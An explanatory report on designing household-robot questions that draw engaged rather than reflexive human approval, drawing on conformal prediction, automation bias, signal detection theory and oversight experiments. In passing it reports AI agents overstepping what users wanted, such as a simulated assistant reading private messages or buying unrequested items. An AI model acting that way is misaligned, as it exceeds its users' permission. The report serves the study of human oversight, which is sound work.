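# Designing robot queries that elicit engaged judgment rather than reflexive approval

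## Why household robots ask people, and why approval becomes automatic

A household robot does chores in a private home, such as tidying a kitchen or loading a dishwasher. Many newer designs use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn a spoken instruction into a series of steps. Such robots are already on sale. The Norwegian-US company 1X offers a humanoid called Neo for US$20,000. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that when a chore is too tricky for Neo, a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset takes over remotely. Usually, the robot can instead ask somebody who lives in the house, and go ahead or stop depending on the reply.

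A robot's question protects the household only if the person's answer depends on whether the proposed action is safe. Reflexive approval is saying yes without examining the proposal. A person exercises engaged judgment when they would have answered differently had the proposal been unsafe. The catch rate is the share of unsafe proposals that a person refuses or corrects, so someone who approves everything has a catch rate of zero.

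A robot clearing a crowded counter plans to put a plastic cutting board on the glass hob. A glass hob stays hot for a while after someone turns it off, and the robot's camera can't distinguish a hot ring from a cold one. If the ring is hot, the board will melt. This is the suspected hazard, the specific harm the robot predicts its action might cause. The robot could make a permission request, which asks only whether it may proceed, such as "May I put the board on the hob?" Or it could ask a content question, which asks for a fact it needs, such as "Has anyone used the left ring in the last half hour?" Someone on the sofa can answer the permission request with one word, without thinking about the hob.

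### How a robot decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton and Google DeepMind, presents KnowNo, the best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask a person. The robot's language model writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as a confidence score.

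Raw scores are unreliable because language models can be confident and wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The designers collect N example situations (400 in the experiments) and label the right step in each. For every example, they compute 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right step. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one that is a fraction ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N of the way up, called q̂, where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks a person if more than one does.

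Suppose q̂ is 0.85, so the cut-off is 0.15. The model scores "board on the hob" at 0.55, "board in the drying rack" at 0.30 and "board in the drawer" at 0.10. The first two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks the person which one to choose. If the hob had scored 0.88, it would have been the only option above the cut-off, and the robot would have put the board there without asking. Ren and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

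If new situations resemble the calibration examples, the set of surviving options is guaranteed to contain the right step with probability at least 1 − ε. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a robot running KnowNo asked for help in 67% of situations. With a simpler rule tuned to the same planning success, it asked in 81%. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home would ask less often. It would still ask more questions if the household wanted a lower ε.

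Having the right step among the options ensures that the robot does the right thing only if the person helps "faithfully", an assumption Ren and colleagues state explicitly. In their proof, the person picks the right option whenever the set contains it and halts the robot otherwise. If the robot asks in a share r of situations, and the person answers a share w of those questions wrongly, the failure rate can rise from ε to as much as ε + r × w. With ε at 0.15, r at 0.67 and one wrong answer in five, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 72%. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

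KnowNo asks people to clarify instructions (which bowl did you mean?), not to supply facts that the robot's sensors missed. Its guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model fully describes the objects in the scene. If that text lists "glass hob, empty" but omits the hob's temperature, the model could give the hob a very high score, and the robot would not ask about it.

Later work refined how robots decide when to ask and what options to offer. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had the model retrieve worked examples of reasoning before scoring its options. They also distinguished errors that can't be identified just by counting questions: asking when the task is clear, acting confidently but wrongly, and asking the wrong question, such as offering Coke, Sprite or an apple to someone who wants a soda. Their success rate measures whether the robot's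 options include what the user intended, but not the quality of the user's reply. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the earlier calibration method to a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that checks a robot's candidate actions.

Careless answers could do more damage in systems that keep recalibrating after installation. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) studied methods that adjust their threshold using reports on whether earlier predictions were right, and found that false reports can severely degrade the guarantee. They did not study robots, and they modeled false reports as arbitrary flips of a yes-or-no report. If a robot learned from a person's reflexive yes to a bad proposal, that yes would be such a flip.

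### An answerer that ignores the wording

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop the assumption that the person always answers correctly. They simulate a robot arm that has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a human what went wrong. A script stands in for the human. It names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer ("hard to say from here") 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

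Penalties are measured in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong repair as 10 plus the correct one that must follow, and a question as 3 for the interruption. If a is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average penalty is 11 − 10a for acting and 6 − 1.5a for asking. These are equal at a ≈ 0.59, so a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4, against 7.0 for acting) and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0, against 4.8 for asking).

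Pathak and Krishna tested six modest-sized open vision-language models against this standard. The answers helped four models that did no better on their own than always guessing the most common cause, raising their accuracy to between 70 and 81% when they asked. But the models were poor at deciding whether to ask, since none adjusted how often it asked to the penalty for asking.

The script gives the same reply however the question is worded. Pathak and Krishna record this as a limitation, and it matters because the two models whose questions they analysed mostly asked for confirmation of a cause they already suspected, and never asked "what went wrong?" For failures to find an object, 97% of one model's questions and all of the other's sought such confirmation.

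A reflexive approver, unlike the scripted human, says yes to whatever cause the robot names, so the reply only repeats the robot's own diagnosis and gives it no reason to trust the confirmation. Asking this person carries a penalty of 3 + (11 − 10a), which is worse than acting without asking at every level of accuracy. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the penalty is 10.0, compared with 5.4 when it asks the scripted human.

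Pathak and Krishna did vary the wording of the *answer*. When the human implied the cause ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of naming it in the robot's own terms, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. The other two models showed no change beyond noise. So a content question also requires more of the robot, because "I made soup earlier" is a good answer about the hob only if the robot can work out what follows from it.

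These results all come from simulation, with 35 or 36 test episodes per type of failure. They also concern failures that have already happened, whereas the hob is a hazard that has not yet caused one. One finding probably carries over to real kitchens. The cause of a dropped object could be identified with 99% accuracy from the robot's force sensors, but with at most 55% accuracy from its camera. Similarly, a robot with an infrared thermometer would not need to ask about the hob.

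### Habit, reliance and quick thinking

Unlike the script, real people change their answers with repetition. Their attention to a signal weakens when it keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. The standard scientific definition, from Rankin and colleagues in 2009 and quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, is a decline in response that results from repeated stimulation and not from tired senses or muscles. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists its usual properties. Frequent signals produce it faster and intense ones more slowly. It spreads to other signals that share features with the first, and it fades after a pause. A novel signal restores the response, but this effect also weakens with repetition. Most of the evidence comes from simple responses in animals, so applying it to spoken questions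 is an analogy. If the analogy holds, forty questions about cups and towels will dull a person's response to the forty-first, about the hob, when all of them begin with "May I put".

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners who supervise software agents similarly described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The study therefore warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent.

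Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong suggestion, whatever the reason for accepting it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that it is the most frequent kind of error in experiments where people make decisions with AI help.

One proposed cause is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for themselves. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces, covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows a bad recommendation, such as by saying yes when the robot asks to put the board on a hot hob. The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes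 an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Judging a mammogram is hard, whereas anyone in the kitchen can test a hob by holding a hand above it, so the comparison holds best when the person answers from another room.

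Psychologists often explain such lapses by distinguishing fast from deliberate thinking. Fast (Type 1) thinking is automatic and needs little working memory, while deliberate (Type 2) thinking is slow and lets a person simulate what would happen. In a common version of the theory, summarised in *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions*, fast thinking supplies a default answer that deliberate thinking may overrule. But the two are not so cleanly divided. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* disputes the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers, and *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that most people who end with the analytical answer to a reasoning problem had already given it as their first quick response. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of reflexive approval, since someone who has just taken a pan off the left ring can say "no,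 it's hot" in under a second.

### When a look is worth taking

Automatic approval can come from habit or bias, but Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often choose it after weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In one of their maze-solving experiments, overreliance on a simulated AI fell as the payment for a correct answer rose.

The choice can be written as a short rule. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, d the chance that a look reveals the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of looking. Someone who approves blindly expects to lose p × L. Someone who looks first expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, plus c for the effort. Looking is the better policy when

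p × d × L > c.

Suppose a robot asks before putting a board on the hob. The hob is hot one time in 200, looking reveals the heat four times in five, and a melted board takes 30 minutes to scrape off. Each look then saves an average of 1/200 × 0.8 × 1,800 seconds, or 7.2 seconds. If getting up to look takes 15 seconds, 200 looks would take 50 minutes and save an average of 24, so by this estimate it is sensible to say yes without looking.

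Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a fuller version for people who check AI-drafted documents, in which the checker also decides how long to look. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Checking is worthwhile only while the machine's error rate exceeds κ divided by the net loss from a missed error. Above that threshold, a checker with accurate beliefs lets errors through at the threshold rate however good the machine is, so a better machine saves time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors. Below the threshold, the checker stops looking and every error gets through. If a hot ring takes 10 seconds to notice on average, the threshold for the board is 10/1,800, or one in 180, so a robot that is wrong once in 200 times falls just below it.

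The rule depends on beliefs that can easily be wrong. If one ring in 200 is hot, more than a third of households would get through 200 approvals without a melted board, and could easily conclude that the robot is never wrong. In Lijo's model, when errors are common enough that the checker still does some checking, believing the machine is ten times better than it is leads to almost five times as much loss as believing it is ten times worse.

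The losses also vary. If the board could start a fire that took 500 hours to put right, the same look would be worth two hours. A person who has correctly learned that these questions aren't worth their attention will answer the question about the board the same way unless something makes it stand out.

The robot may also know that this occasion is unusual. Perhaps it saw a pan on the left ring ten minutes ago, so the chance that the hob is hot is one in five. Looking at the hob before answering is then worth nearly five minutes. But if the robot only asks "May I put the board on the hob?", the person doesn't learn this and assumes the average risk.

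## How to tell a considered approval from a reflexive one

A yes from the person on the sofa sounds the same whether or not they thought about the hob. It was an engaged answer if they would have said no had the ring been hot. Likewise, a refusal was engaged if they would have agreed had the ring been cold.

An approval is engaged if the person would have refused a bad proposal, however quickly they reply. A cook who has used only the right ring all day approves in under a second, and her approval is engaged because she would have refused just as quickly if the left ring had been hot. Her father reads the robot's message twice, studies the photo of the counter and approves, as he always does, because he assumes the robot knows best. His approval is reflexive despite the time he took, because nothing he could have found would have changed his reply. Her brother refuses everything, so his catch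 rate is 100%, but he also blocks every good proposal, and switching the robot off would protect the household just as well.

Her son is a harder case. He refuses because he wants the board for a sandwich, and the ring happens to be hot. A log would record a catch, but he would have refused with the ring cold too, and if he hadn't been hungry he would have let the board melt. If he refuses because the kitchen smells of fried onions, his reason is still poor, but his answers depend more on the facts, because the smell tends to go with a hot ring and so his answers will follow the hazard more often than not.

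Asking for the reason helps expose refusals that were right only by luck. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test on an AI reviewer of scientific code. The reviewer rejected 46 pieces of code that contained a planted defect, and a language model then read its stated reasons. In 44 cases the reviewer had named the planted defect. A robot could likewise ask "why not?" after a refusal, though people can give a plausible reason afterwards that had nothing to do with their answer.

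An answer also can't depend on facts the person doesn't have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Somebody upstairs who is asked about the hob is in a similar position. Unless they remember who cooked last or go down and look, they can't give a considered yes, and "I don't know" is their best answer.

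### What an approval rate leaves out

No one can repeat the same moment with an unsafe proposal to see whether the person would still approve, so in practice a test for considered approval has to compare a person's answers to many unsafe proposals with their answers to many safe ones. The approval rate combines the two sets of answers, so it can't be used for this comparison.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 queries propose something unsafe. One reviewer refuses 16 of the unsafe proposals and wrongly refuses 10 of the safe ones. Another refuses 26 proposals at random. Both approve 97.4% of the proposals, but the random refusals stop only 0.52 unsafe ones on average (26 × 20/1,000).

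| Reviewer | Unsafe proposals refused (of 20) | Safe proposals refused (of 980) | Approval rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mostly unsafe proposals | 16 | 10 | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Refuses 26 at random | 0.5 | 25.5 | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Refuses everything | 20 | 980 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Stops every hazard but is jumpy | 20 | 60 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

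The share of correct answers is not a much better guide. Because most proposals are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98.0% of the time, more often than the jumpy reviewer who catches every hazard.

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is not enough to establish that many users click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 2% of the prompts were unsafe, a flawless reviewer would approve 98%. The 39% refusal rate for whole plans is ambiguous in the same way, since plans may be wrong more often than commands.

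Approval logs can also miss the moments when people step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They would look like the least attentive group if judged by approval rate alone.

Research on AI advice has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, and eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis object that agreement doesn't show whether people accepted the good advice and rejected the bad. The definition of appropriate reliance they adopt is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which is close to the definition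 of engaged judgment.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

An approval rate combines a person's ability to tell unsafe proposals from safe ones with their general tendency to approve. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. For a household robot, a hit is the refusal of an unsafe proposal and a false alarm is the refusal of a safe one. The hit rate H is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe proposals that the person refuses.

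Two quantities follow from these rates, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, and Z(0.8) is 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below that point. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells unsafe proposals from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of danger they want before they refuse, so someone reluctant to refuse has a high c.

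The reviewer who caught 16 of 20 has H = 0.80 and F = 10/980, or about 0.01, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. For the random refuser, H and F are both 0.026, so d′ is zero. d′ is undefined for reviewers who refuse everything or nothing, because Z is infinite at 0 and 1, but H − F is correctly zero for both.

Separating suspicion from the ability to recognise hazards matters when a redesigned question raises the catch rate. Suppose a family catches 50% of unsafe proposals and refuses 2% of safe ones. After a scare with a melted board, it catches 80% and refuses 11%. Its d′ is about 2.05 both times, so the family has become more suspicious but no better at recognising a hazard, and it now makes more than five times as many needless refusals. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models, points out that the two kinds of change call for opposite design decisions.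 A family might still prefer to be more suspicious if a missed hazard could burn the house down.

Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind that accuracy did not reveal. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations declared a theme present on weaker evidence, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The group given only tools had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Knowing more about the subject raised d′ but did not protect against the shift. Word puzzles are very different from kitchen tasks, so the effect sizes won't carry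 over, but a trial of robot questions that reported only accuracy could miss the same kind of shift.

People also shift their criterion when hazards are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a classic search experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say studies consistently find that people mainly demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, rather than seeing it less well. Several of the experiments they review found a stronger shift when people learned after each answer whether it was right. People get that kind of feedback at home each time a board doesn't melt. A trial in which a third of the proposals are unsafe will therefore probably overstate the share of unsafe proposals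 that people would catch in a household where one in 200 is unsafe.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the reply. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

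Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier that decides on commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed (5%), so having them review those commands would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

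Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused about 3% of harmless prompts, which is the overall refusal rate among real users, their d′ was about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 after 50 prompts. At 0.2, their answers would hardly have depended on what the prompt said. But if the tired testers approved almost everything and refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, their 5% catch rate after 50 prompts would give a d′ of 0.9, no lower than at the start. Most of the dangerous commands got through either way, but the remedies would differ, because people who can still recognise danger may need only a reason to act on it.

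Some of the decline within sessions may reflect differences between people rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, people who rush through prompts may make up a larger share of those who saw it late.

The 89% should also be read alongside a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports one for an earlier version, whose classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The post concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

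The 13.6% catch rate may not apply well to homes. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they had little reason to read carefully under the rule that weighs the effort of checking against the loss it prevents. People protecting their own kitchens should do better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a product to support, since the article reporting the experiment announces auto mode as the new default. Judging a software command takes more expertise than checking a hob. Most importantly for robot designers, Anthropic tested only one style of permission request, so the experiment doesn't show what the same people would have caught if the prompt had explained the danger or asked them for a fact.

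A smaller experiment, closer to domestic life, reports both rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of these, 34 had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. This group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

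These people were clearly reading the prompts. But they answered only 18 each, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and each prompt described the action in plain words, with the recipient or the amount. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%.

Yan's scoring also has a problem that any home study would share, because many household questions have no right answer apart from what the family wants. A melted board is clearly an error, but 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them may have been glad of it. The study counts each of those approvals as a failure. Without that item, the catch rate rises to 68%.

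### Feelings, reply times and edits

People can't reliably report whether they were paying attention. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance and answered only the prompts that those rules sent back to them. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who answered every prompt, yet the group felt no less in control.

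Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose judging approvals by how reviewers behave. Under their scheme, a bank could describe an AI agent as working under human approval only if the logs showed reviewers taking time over approvals, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the logs showed reflexive acceptance, the bank would have to class the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. The scheme is a draft, and Hsu and colleagues report no test of how well these signs identify careful reviewers.

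Reply time is the weakest of these signs. The cook was engaged when she approved within one second, while her father answered slowly without being engaged. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for those who got a bare recommendation, but were no more accurate. Very short times are still somewhat informative, because a yes that arrives before the robot has named the object can't depend on the robot's words, though the person may have seen the board in its gripper.

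Counting edits can understate how much people notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts marked 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones as wrong, so they could partly tell them apart (d′ is about 1.1). But they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of those without one. Someone who looked only at revisions would have concluded that the experts barely noticed the errors.

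Another problem with refusal rates is that they depend on the robot. If a software update halves the number of unsafe proposals, an attentive person will refuse less often, and their log will look more like that of someone who approves proposals without reading them.

### Planted checks

The most direct measure is a planted check, a harmless test query whose correct answer the robot already has. For example, the robot asks soon after dinner whether it may put the board on the left ring, which a sensor confirms is hot. It keeps the board in its gripper whatever the person replies. Hsu and colleagues recommend that banks do the same by occasionally inserting wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect.

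Airports have the longest experience with this. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags, and officers learned immediately when a threat they had spotted was planted.

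Officers' scores on the planted images did predict how well they caught real objects. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught a larger share of planted images than of real objects. In an earlier study at an international airport, officers had judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A score of 90% on planted checks therefore doesn't mean the person would catch 90% of real hazards.

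*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports the same gap in software that screens an AI's answers to database questions. The software stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on their type, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI produced by itself. People's scores also depend on how hard the planted errors are to spot, so whoever writes the checks largely decides the score. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

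Measuring attention with planted checks also takes many of them. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per officer to rank officers with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, and more once most officers scored above 90%. A robot that asks 20 questions a day and plants checks at the airport's rate would need almost six months to collect 100. Gross inattention can be detected much sooner. Ten straight misses are good evidence of rubber-stamping, because a person who catches half of all planted hazards would miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

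Planted hazards give only the hit rate. The false-alarm rate has to come from ordinary safe questions. The airport data couldn't provide it, because officers reject many bags for reasons such as oversized liquids, and the system didn't record which rejections were mistakes. A household robot would have a similar problem whenever somebody refused a safe action for another reason, such as wanting the counter left alone.

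Even so, a manufacturer that never runs such tests can show little more than that its robot asks for approval. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss the choice between checklists and experiments for systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, whose human overseers must be able to intervene effectively. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. Finding out whether overseers detect errors takes experiments, which are expensive and whose results may not carry over from one setting to another.

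Planted checks also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and revealed it afterwards, or inserted a short block in which half the displays had one, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than double screening at improving cancer detection.

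The improvement was also narrow. When students had two letters to look for, the gain for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. A family that regularly gets planted questions about hot rings may become good at judging those but stay just as careless when the robot asks to put bleach next to the cooking oil.

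## Asking about the facts instead of asking for permission

A planted check can show that a family approves everything, but it doesn't change the robot's ordinary questions. Designers can also have the robot ask for a fact that determines whether its plan is safe, instead of asking the family to approve the plan.

### Five ways to ask about the hob

The robot holding the plastic board could phrase its question in at least five ways.

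| Form | How the robot might ask | What someone can reply without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | "May I put the board on the hob?" | "Yes" |
| Yes/no question about a fact | "Has anyone used the left ring in the last half hour?" | "No", if that is the usual answer |
| Choice among options | "Which rings have been on since six: left, right, both or neither?" | Whichever option comes first |
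| Open question | "What has been cooking this evening?" | "Not sure" |
| Re-entry of a key detail | The robot shows a photo with the board's destination outlined and asks the person to name the spot | Nothing that would be accepted, except by luck |

A person can answer either a permission request or a yes/no question about a fact with one word, but answering the permission request well takes more reasoning. The person has to remember that plastic melts, wonder whether the ring is hot, and connect the two. When the robot asks about a fact instead, it has already done that reasoning and is missing only that fact. The person has less to work out but has to observe or remember something.

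Questions about what to do can be easier to answer out of habit than questions about facts. KnowNo's multiple-choice queries list actions, such as putting the board on the hob or in the rack, so someone who always leaves boards on the hob can pick that option without thinking. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions for testing robots, includes the example of heating buffalo wings in a microwave when several plates are available. If the robot asks "Which plate?", the person may name a favourite without considering the microwave. "Which of these plates has a metal rim?" is harder to answer by just naming a favourite.

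About 15% of the *AmbiK* instructions are ambiguous in a way that affects safety, and every instruction comes with a clarifying question and its answer. But Ivanova and colleagues scored robots only on whether they recognised the ambiguity, not on the questions they asked, because most of the methods they tested had no specific way of writing questions. Most of the evidence about how to word questions therefore comes from outside robotics.

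Re-entry is unusual because the robot already knows the answer. It learns only whether the person has noticed which ring it means, and nothing about the ring's temperature. Since it can mark the reply as right or wrong, each question is also a small test of attention.

### Taking away the habitual yes

The argument for content questions has two premises:

1. A habit of saying yes works only while yes is nearly always an acceptable answer.
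2. A content question has no answer that is nearly always acceptable.

If both are true, the habit stops working, and the person has to consult the kitchen, or their memory of it, to answer.

The premise about habit is plausible. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its later announcement gave the figure as 97%. Most of the time, nothing bad follows from approving. The premise about content questions holds for only some questions, and a little information theory shows which.

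A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If people answer yes a share p of the time, their replies carry on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits each. The less predictable the answer, the higher the figure.

| Question | How the answers fall | Bits per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | 93% yes | 0.37 |
| Permission request | 97% yes | 0.19 |
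| "Is the left ring hot?", asked every time | 1 in 200 yes | 0.05 |
| "Is the left ring hot?", asked after the robot saw a pan there | 1 in 5 yes | 0.72 |
| Yes/no question about a fact | Evenly split | 1 |
| Choice among four options | All equally likely | 2 |

A robot that asked about the left ring before every trip to the hob would get even more predictable answers than one that asked for permission. The family would learn to say "no" without thinking, just as they would have learned to say "yes". Replacing permission requests with questions about facts is therefore not enough. The robot also has to ask only when it has some reason for suspicion, or ask about something that varies more, such as which ring the cook used last.

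These figures are also only an upper limit on what the robot can learn from a reply. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would produce one bit per reply and reveal nothing about the hob. The two reviewers from the earlier comparison each approved 97.4% of proposals, so they have the same H, 0.17 bits. Replies from the reviewer who caught 16 of the 20 unsafe proposals each gave about 0.08 bits of information about whether the proposal was safe, while replies from the one who refused at random gave none.

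Rewording the question also can't make a rare hazard more informative. If 2% of proposals are unsafe, learning whether a given proposal is unsafe provides 0.14 bits of information on average, however the question is phrased. The rest of a two-bit answer is about other things, such as which ring someone cooked on. Those extra bits are still useful because they make a thoughtless reply likely to be wrong. A person who always says "left" will be wrong three times in four, and a robot that saw the soup pan on the right-hand ring can tell that the answer is wrong.

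### One click against typing the patient's initials

The best experimental evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors ordering drugs and tests on a computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first counted these mistakes by searching the records for orders placed for one patient, cancelled within ten minutes, and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. Using this measure, they estimated that staff at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested nine a year for an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about the same group's research.

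The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. Another saw the patient's name, gender and age when opening the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen. In this report's terms, the click is a permission request and the typing is re-entry.

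The click reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-placed order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Typing the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, and the trial was large and took place during ordinary work, so typing the details very probably prevented more of these errors than the click, though it didn't prevent most of them.

Re-entry also took longer, adding 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). That paper describes a later project at a hospital in the Bronx, where staff had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. They could correct one mistyped entry, but a second blocked the order. The extra step took 6.2 seconds on average, and 4.0 for people who had got used to it. Cancelled and re-placed orders fell 35%, from about six a week to four. The project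 lasted eight weeks and had no control group, and with so few events, some of the fall could be due to chance.

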